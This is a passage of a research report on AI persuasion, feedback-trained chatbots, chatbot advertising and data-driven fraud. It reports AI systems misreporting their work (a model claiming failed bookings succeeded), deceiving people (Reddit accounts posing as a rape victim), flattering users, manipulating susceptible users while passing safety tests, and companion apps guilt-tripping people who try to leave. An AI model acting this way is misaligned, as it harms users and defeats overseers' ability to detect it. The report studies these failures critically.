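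The experiment is a weaker test of targeted persuasion than it sounds, because only about 26% of the presidential ads aimed to persuade. About 46% asked for donations, and most of the ads reached the party's own supporters. The experiment also could not rule out a good return. Allcott and colleagues estimated 14 net votes per $1,000 of ads, or about $70 per vote, counting a switch from one candidate to the other as two votes. The confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 30 votes. An earlier estimate for television ads was six votes per $1,000.

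Their comparison with earlier trials of digital ads shows how hard it is to measure effects of this size. Researchers can't distinguish an estimate from zero unless it is at least about twice its standard error, and none of these estimates is that large.

| Election | Net votes per 1,000 ad views | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
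| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Florida race for the US House, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23.09 | 14.21 |
| US presidential election, 2020 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Five of the six estimates are positive, so the ads probably did something. The 2020 ads cost $25 per 1,000 views, and at that price a third of a vote is cheap enough for campaigns to keep buying. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) reports that American federal and gubernatorial campaigns spent $1.3 billion on Meta and Google ads in the 2024 election cycle. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which targeted ads changed turnout among some groups of voters.

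*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that chatbots' success in studies has not carried over to the real world. The table gives reason for caution about that conclusion. If researchers can barely detect the effect of six weeks of every political ad on Facebook, they could easily miss an AI campaign of the same strength.

Public health advertisers have the same difficulty when they test whether an ad has changed beliefs. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) covers 819 randomized experiments that 174 organizations ran on Facebook and Instagram, using surveys to measure the outcome. Only 27 showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. The other ads may still have worked, because one experiment can easily miss a small effect, but most of these advertisers could not tell from their own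 test whether their ads had changed beliefs.

### Matched ads and mixed audiences

In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues matched Facebook ads to personality, for instance with one version for extraverts and another for introverts. They could not observe personality directly, so they targeted people by proxy, using recorded interests that tend to go with a trait. Matched ads drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* calls this study the first experimental test of the approach that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, turned out to be using.

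Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random, so the matched and mismatched versions may have reached different people. Braun and Schwartz later described the same distortion in platform A/B tests. In a hypothetical audience where half the people click on ads often and half rarely, ad B could be 10% better than ad A with both halves and still get a lower overall click rate, because the platform showed it mostly to people who rarely click.

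| | Click rate, frequent clickers | Click rate, others | Share of views that go to frequent clickers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 3.0% | 1.0% | 80% | 2.6% |
| Ad B | 3.3% | 1.1% | 50% | 2.2% |

Ad A wins by 18% although it is worse for everyone, and a bigger test would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Because of this problem, the personality-matching experiment could not separate the effect of the match from the effect of who saw the ad, though the matching may still have worked. Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning people to groups before delivery begins and then comparing everyone in each group, including those who never saw the ad, as Allcott and colleagues did in their trial.

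The same doubt applies to AI-written ads on Facebook. Jiang and colleagues' adjusted model raised click rates by 6.7%, but the gain may have come from better wording, or the new wording may have helped Facebook find more willing readers. The email trial by Lee and colleagues is easier to interpret because the researchers' software, not an ad auction, divided the recipients among the versions.

A fraudster who stays on the platform, like the seller mentioned earlier, has little reason to care why ad A won. He would regret choosing it only if he sent it to everyone on a broker's list or spent enough on the platform to reach the whole audience. In either case, ad A would get 2.0% and ad B 2.2%. Part of what he learned from the test is therefore useful only while he keeps his advertising account, so closing the account does him more harm. Investigators who have only the text of a successful scam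 ad also can't fully explain its success without the platform's delivery records.

### The Reddit experiment

One experiment tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich replied to 1,061 posts through AI-run accounts. A language model chose the best of 16 drafts for each post, and a researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

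Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports these results.

| Who replied | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had the author's inferred traits | 18.0% |
| AI that had only the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on past winning replies | 9.0% |
| Human members | 2.7% |

Another model guessed the traits (gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics) from the author's last 100 posts and comments. Using them raised the AI's success rate by 1.2 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error and consistent with the small gains from profiles in most laboratory studies. Many human replies were probably hasty, but even without the traits, the AI had a higher success rate than about 96% of the members who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

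The rates may be too high. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because those posts had since been deleted. Counting every deleted post as a failure would lower the 16.8% rate to about 8%, still almost three times the human rate. The audience was also unusually receptive, since everyone in it had asked for counterarguments. A delta can mark a small concession, and nobody checked whether the change of view lasted.

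The AI also lied about who it was. It posed, for example, as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). A reader cannot check a stranger's account of abuse and may feel cruel for doubting it. The draft does not separate replies that used invented experiences from those that didn't, so it cannot show how much of the AI's success came from deception rather than argument.

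The forum prohibits undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. The moderators objected that the researchers had collected personal details and deceived people without consent. They also said the team had switched from the arguments its ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without seeking new approval. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people.

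The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee. Reddit removed the accounts and began to pursue the researchers legally, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team then apologized, promised not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

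The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Secrecy did remove two distortions of laboratory work, since participants were not paid and did not know that researchers were watching. But it also made the result much less useful. The study survives only as a short draft, written while the experiment was still running and not reviewed by any journal. Outsiders cannot reanalyze the data, and repeating the study properly would require deceiving another community. The 17% is best read as a sign that AI can argue well with people who want an argument, and it is a poor estimate of how many people such accounts could persuade elsewhere.

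The draft says that users never suspected the comments came from AI, but Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms.

### A persuasive chatbot in ordinary use

A field experiment can still work when participants have consented to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the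 end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 pp, not distinguishable from zero |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 pp |

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, even though participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mention the subject, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% had still never seen a mention. When the subject did come up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings read more of its argument, but their views shifted no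 further.

The covert group was also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, though the differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations). This changes the earlier estimate that a company with its own chatbot could persuade a voter for about $1, which assumed that every user would sit through a full argument. Few do in ordinary use, and the company would lose more by driving users away than it would spend on persuading them.

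Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a fixed instruction and did not use people's reactions to improve it. A company with 100 million users could test many instructions and find differences far too small to show up among 3,160 people. Even an effect of one percentage point would amount to a million of its users. Outsiders would have some chance of catching covert persuasion, because it has to appear in the replies, and auditors can send the same questions over time and watch for a change.

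The scarcity of openings may be specific to politics. Elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in late September 2026, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues. People who want to buy something raise the subject themselves, as the readers did in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, which gives a seller's chatbot an opening.

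## Deployed AI products tuned on how users respond

The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' trial argued about basic income because the researchers had instructed it to. Training a chatbot on how users respond can make it manipulative even if the company never instructs it to be.

### How approval becomes a habit

Companies use reinforcement learning in the last stage of training a language model. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. Paid annotators have supplied many of the ratings, but users supply them too when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users' ratings cost the company nothing, and that pleasing users tends to increase how much they use the product.

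A rating records how someone felt at the time. People may approve of a reply that solved their problem, merely agreed with them, or hid a mistake, and training rewards all three alike. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling people what they want to hear.

Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a great deal of it. Jiang and colleagues trained their ad writer to maximize its score minus β times its distance from the original model. Without their length penalty, and with distance measured in the standard way, that objective has an exact solution. If flattering replies score higher than frank ones by a fixed gap g, then

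odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(g ÷ β)

Suppose the original model flatters in 10% of its replies, or odds of 1 to 9. If g equals β, training multiplies the odds by 2.7 and raises the share to 23%. If the company trains harder, cutting β to a third of g, training multiplies the original odds by 20 and raises the share to 69%, although users like flattery no more than before.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this kind of amplification in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the paper, earlier evidence was mostly observational and often left unclear whether the learned ratings, the training algorithm or both made models more sycophantic. The formula above combines the two, since g comes from the ratings and β from the algorithm.

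The same training can teach a model to treat people differently. As a made-up example, suppose 2% of users approve when a chatbot tells them one more drink won't hurt, and most others don't.

| Users | Frank reply | Indulgent reply |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of users | 80% | 20% |
| The susceptible 2% | 30% | 90% |

A model that answers everyone the same way gets its highest approval, 79% of users, by being frank. A model that can tell from the conversation which users are susceptible can indulge only them, which raises approval to 80.2%. Nobody has to design this distinction, because each rating adjusts how the model replies in similar conversations. The company would probably welcome the 1.2-point increase.

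### What models learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small downloadable model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new ones.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the ticket was booked, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about one.

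Those results partly reflect the setup, because the researchers wrote users who rewarded bad behavior. In a more informative test, the researchers made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible, describing them in background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. The result also held when the notes did not say outright that these users were gullible.

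Mixing in conventional safety training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and instead tried to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

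Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one trained on users of whom 2% were susceptible. Auditors who send a chatbot the same questions over time might expose covert political persuasion, but they would probably miss this behavior too, unless their questions resembled those of a susceptible person. The company has the real conversations, so it is much better placed to detect the behavior.

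The study had no human participants, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. They found similar behavior in larger models, up to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained the models to optimize only one or two replies ahead, because longer horizons made training unstable. The study therefore doesn't show what a model would learn if a company rewarded it for bringing people back the next month.

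*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users' values or actions seemed to have actually been distorted, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs about reality. People may find it easier to notice that they acted badly on a chatbot's advice than that they now believe something untrue. The pattern does not prove that users reward the harmful part, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

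### Training to win customers and voters

Models can also be trained on which messages win a competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small downloadable models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters who commented on pairs of messages and chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. One method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. Another model checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for the method that included comment prediction.

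| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Share of messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
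| Social media (disinformation) | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Disinformation rose in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The trade-off is less clear than the abstract suggests, because the 6.3% increase in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing that it pairs come from different training methods.

The false claims seem to have contributed little to the wins. Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product 0.32 percentage points more often after training. Even if all of those extra pitches had won their comparisons instead of half, that would explain only 0.16 points of a 5.9-point lead. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% with almost no gain in sales. Training seems to have produced a more confident, specific style that sometimes included invented details, such as calling a watch case silicone when the listing gave no material.

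If so, a seller could remove the false pitches and keep nearly all of the gain. But a seller who looks only at sales has no reason to check for false ones. Similarly, false claims did not make political chatbots more persuasive. Over a million pitches, Llama's increase would mean about 3,200 more misleading ones.

Real people also preferred Llama's trained pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, so it is unknown whether human voters or social media users would favor the other trained messages.

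### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In an early assessment, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company has not shown how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

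Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. The company chose to rely on the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

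The model had become too good at winning users' approval, and the A/B test measured whether users liked it, so a bigger test would not have helped.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

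OpenAI's promises do not include dropping user ratings from training. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's user forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The sycophancy was obvious and lasted only a few days. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users who respond to flattery, as in the simulations, OpenAI's staff and most of the public would have noticed nothing unusual.

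### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend, partner or fictional character. Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or ads, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o simulated the user 200 times per app, each time chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye.

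Together, five of the apps answered with a manipulative message in 374 of 1,000 cases. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, which shows that a companion app can avoid the tactic.

The researchers then built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes before sending a goodbye. After its reply, participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

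| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
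| Guilt ("I exist solely for you") | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity kept people in the conversation after the fear-of-missing-out message, while anger made them write more after every kind of manipulative reply. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The team read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the software. A company's engagement data does not distinguish people who are trying again to leave from people who are enjoying the conversation.

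The average effect on time spent is small. In data from three other chatbots, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23% of conversations. If a chatbot always used the most effective line, it would add about 9 to 19 seconds to the average conversation. But more than half of users said goodbye in long conversations, so the extra time would come mostly from the heaviest users of companions.

The tactics also have a downside for the company. In a later experiment, they made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, and needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. A short A/B test would measure the extra minutes of use but miss most of the departures.

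The audit doesn't show that optimization produced these replies. The fear-of-missing-out line added about three times as much time as the most common tactic, yet it made up less than a sixth of the manipulative replies. If the companies had tuned their goodbyes for time spent, that line should have dominated. The chatbots may have picked up clinginess from romantic fiction and role-play in their training data, or from the instructions that define a character. Either way, a company that decides to test goodbyes already has these variants to compare.

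### Ads in the assistant

A company can also earn money from its assistant through advertising. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* notes that Google announced ads in its AI-written search summaries in October 2024. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), an industry guide, reports that Microsoft shows ads in its Copilot assistant and that the AI search company Perplexity has abandoned them. Meta, as already described, uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads.

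In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers and were available in more than 40 countries.

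ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its replies to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction. Advertisers use up to 280 characters of ordinary language to describe the conversations they want, instead of buying keywords. An ad that fits the conversation well can beat one with a higher bid. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

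OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the data used to choose which ads a person sees. ChatGPT always uses the current conversation and can use general location and language. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the ads a person has clicked or hidden. Users can turn personalization off, or remove ads from the free plan in exchange for fewer messages. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

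Cox (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can target people by uploading a list of email addresses, phone numbers or phone identifiers. OpenAI then checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users. Dellinger (2026) explains in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* that OpenAI does not tell the advertiser who matched. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI told 404 Media that an audience needs at least 25,000 matched users.

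The minimum prevents anyone from targeting a single person with an ad, but it does little to stop someone who wants to target a whole group. The Duke researchers paid 12 to 32 cents per record, so 25,000 records would cost $3,000 to $8,000, or somewhat more if not everyone on the list uses ChatGPT.

OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive conversations, but its examples are health, mental health and politics, not money trouble. If the woman whose rent payment bounced asks ChatGPT how to get through the month, she describes her problem in her own words and reveals more than Meta could infer from her clicks. The budgeting company could then pay to appear under the reply. Financial advertisers have to meet stricter criteria, so a fraudster should find it harder to advertise there.

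### What people notice

A labeled card below a chatbot's answer probably influences users weakly compared with an answer that promotes the product. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, the large effect appeared only when the chatbot promoted the sponsored books in its own words.

Participants rarely noticed that the chatbot was steering them. Salvi and colleagues measured what share of the books each participant suspected of being promoted actually were, and gave a zero to anyone who suspected nothing. The average was 18% when the chatbot persuaded openly and 9.5% when it was told to hide its intent. Even with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, it reached only 35%. Most participants did not suspect any steering. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, but they were usually right about which books it had promoted.

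*LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users often failed to recognize personalized ads inside a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies with undisclosed ads. A company that tested disclosed and undisclosed ads might therefore find that the undisclosed version got higher user approval.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models operator instructions that gently favored a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

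The new study repeated the test on twelve models and tried four things a user could type in response. The most effective, asking for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten downloadable models and to zero on two from OpenAI. This defense is easy to use, but people have to think of it, and roughly three-quarters of Salvi's participants did not suspect anything.

### What the companies promise

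OpenAI promises that ads will never influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers will never see conversations, and that it does not "optimize for time spent". Outsiders could check the first promise by comparing answers from accounts with and without ads. The last is harder to check because it depends on what the company measures internally. More messages create more places to put ads, so revenue rises with use whether or not anyone optimizes for it.

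John Battelle, a longtime writer on the search business, doubts that the limits will hold. When OpenAI began selling ads by the click in April 2026, Battelle (2026) argued in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that advertisers could now compare OpenAI's results with those of Google and Meta, and that OpenAI would have to change its products if its results were worse. OpenAI also has a lot of room to grow, since a billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each. By August, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases.

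The anonymous guide *How do ChatGPT ads work?* (chatgptads-info.pages.dev) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned two days after the ads launched. In a *New York Times* essay, she argued that the ad system put at risk the archive people had built up by confiding in ChatGPT. The guide also mentions a press report of internal mock-ups in which sponsored content could get priority in answers. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans.

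As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has kept its promise about answers, but much else about its ads has changed. In February it said it matched ads to topics, past chats and earlier ad clicks, and promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Six months later it let advertisers target ads using uploaded lists.

In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad can now start a conversation with a chatbot that a business sponsors. The promise covers ChatGPT's own answers, not what the sponsor's chatbot writes, and that chatbot is much more like the one that sold books for Salvi and colleagues than a labeled card is.

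OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported few dismissals and no effect on its measures of consumer trust as evidence that the ads do no harm. These figures show whether users object to the ads, but not whether the ads harm them. Users did not object in the A/B tests of April 2025 either.

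## Case reports: fraud and consumer exploitation

The harm that ads do to ChatGPT users is hard to measure, but fraud ends in a payment, which leaves a record. In theory, that makes fraud a better fit for advertising software than politics is. Criminal cases against American data companies and leaked documents from Meta provide evidence to test this theory.

### Selling lists of likely victims

Epsilon Data Management, one of the world's largest marketing companies, pooled records from its roughly 2,000 clients to predict who would respond to each client's mail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2021), the criminal charge against Epsilon, concerns a small sales unit that brought in about 1% of the company's revenue. From 2008 to 2017, the unit sold data on more than 30 million people to dozens of clients that its employees knew were frauds. Some of these clients mailed letters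 telling recipients they had won a large prize and could collect it by paying a small fee, and others sent letters in which a psychic claimed to have had a vision about the recipient. People who paid got nothing of value. Epsilon's employees called them "opportunity seekers", and many were elderly. Epsilon admitted these facts in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) that postponed its prosecution.

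The modeling worked much like lookalike-audience targeting, starting from a client's own customer records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) of two Epsilon employees, the models relied mainly on data from other clients in the same industry. For a sweepstakes fraud, that would largely mean the victims of other sweepstakes frauds. Customers of charities and honest businesses also ended up on the lists, and the frauds' data helped Epsilon find customers for its honest clients. After a federal court stopped one astrology scheme in November 2014, an Epsilon salesman offered another client a model built on the scheme's victims.

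The letters themselves were form letters made to look personal. With a good list, these frauds had no need to tailor their message.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* summarizes evidence from the two employees' trial. One client bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people, or about $109 each. More than 12,000 of them paid over 20 times. Most of the checks in the indictment are for $20. At $20 per payment, these repeat payers, about one victim in 18, would have supplied at least a fifth of the money. The indictment also lists four checks, worth $90 in total, that a victim identified as R.H. mailed within five weeks in 2016.

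Names were cheap compared with postage. A list broker told Heygate (2022), in *WPP's Choreograph contains remnants of data unit that facilitated fraud in US*, that smaller clients of a similar database, iBehavior, paid about $60 to $70 per 1,000 names. If printing and mailing a letter costs 50 cents, a thousand letters cost about $565 including the names, and a fraud that charges $20 breaks even when about 28 people pay. If, hypothetically, an ordinary list produced 20 payments and a modeled list 40, the ordinary list would lose $165 and the modeled list would earn $235. The trial evidence does not show how much modeling raised real response rates, but a client that came back for nearly 100 lists presumably found them worth the price.

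iBehavior belonged to KBM Group, a data company owned by the advertising group WPP. KBM supplied more than a dozen clients that its employees knew were frauds, according to the charge in its own case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2021). After seeing one client's sample letter, a general manager wrote, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." When KBM's finance department checked another client, it found online complaints about scams, and the controller refused to extend credit. The general manager and a vice president persuaded the controller to change course, and KBM then licensed more than 100,000 names to the client. The company's own check had caught the fraud, but the people paid to make sales overruled it.

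Macromark, a Connecticut list brokerage, helped fraudsters buy lists and sell lists of their own victims. It pleaded guilty and admitted that its lists had led to at least $9.5 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million and KBM $42 million. About $161 million of the total was for victims, and up to a million people may receive compensation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consumer Data Victim Compensation*. By September 2024, more than 200,000 people had received $122 million from Epsilon's payment, or about $600 each. That is far more than the $109 average for the single scheme described above, perhaps because many people had lost money to several schemes.

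A judge sentenced the two Epsilon employees to 120 and 48 months in prison. In January 2026, they asked an appeals court to overturn their convictions, and the judges questioned the government's conspiracy case against one of them, according to *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (Konieczny, 2026). Their appeal does not affect Epsilon's own admissions.

Prosecutors could prove these cases because employees had joked about their clients in emails. A broker that sells data without asking questions leaves no such evidence. Duke researchers who bought data on soldiers found several brokers whose checks were easy to pass, so the companies that faced charges may not be the ones that sell the most data to fraudsters.

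### Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

Meta sells most of its ads through software, so a fraudulent business can buy them without any employee knowing what it does. In November and December 2025, Reuters published investigations based on Meta's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. In one document from December 2024, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. In another, it estimated that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

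Together, these figures imply a price of about $1.30 per 1,000 views, roughly a tenth of the rate Australia's Labor Party paid Meta in 2022. Scam ads may run mostly where ad space is cheap, or one of the estimates may be wrong. A broader projection put revenue from scams and banned goods at 10.1% of Meta's 2024 total, or about $16 billion. Scams account for only part of that figure, which also includes illegal gambling and banned medical products.

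Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" and disputed several of them.

| What the documents say | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads. Meta gave no new figure |
| In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
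| Leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to | This is not company policy |
| A team fighting fraud from China had to pause after input from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive | The team was always temporary, and Zuckerberg wanted more effort everywhere |

Stone also said that Meta had cut user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months and removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Neither figure measures how far the 15 billion daily views have fallen. A removed ad might have had a million views or none, and people may stop reporting ads if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of fraudulent messages.

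### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. Among 20 advertisers rated at exactly 95%, about 19 would be fraudsters and one would be honest. Meta's threshold therefore implies that wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Some caution makes sense, since a ban can ruin a small business. But Meta loses revenue from every ban, while its users bear most of the losses from each fraudster who stays.

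Below the threshold, Meta makes suspected fraudsters pay more to win an ad auction. Stone said that tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But the penalty can be too small to stop a fraudster. In the earlier auction example, the fraudster could bid almost $30 for a sale against an honest rival's $10. If the penalty halved the value of his bid to nearly $15, he would still win the slot, provided the two ads were equally likely to lead to a payment.

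The documents also note that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta personalizes ads according to users' interests. We would expect this from the auction formula, since a click suggests that the person will respond to similar ads. Meta's software would then do what Epsilon's employees did when they sold lists of "opportunity seekers", except that nobody needs to know that the advertiser is a fraud. The documents' statement doesn't specify how many more scam ads people see after a click. Meta could find out by turning off personalization of suspicious ads for a random group of users.

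Ad testing helps some frauds less than the earlier formula suggests. The formula assumed that a fraudster's test records the payment itself. That is true of a fake shop that takes payment on its website, but an investment scam may take the money elsewhere. In March 2025, American prosecutors announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud. Its ads on Facebook and Instagram led people into WhatsApp groups, where people in China posed as American investment advisers and steered members into buying overpriced shares. The ad system could record who clicked, but it did not handle the later share purchases that caused the losses, so clicks were only a proxy for payments.

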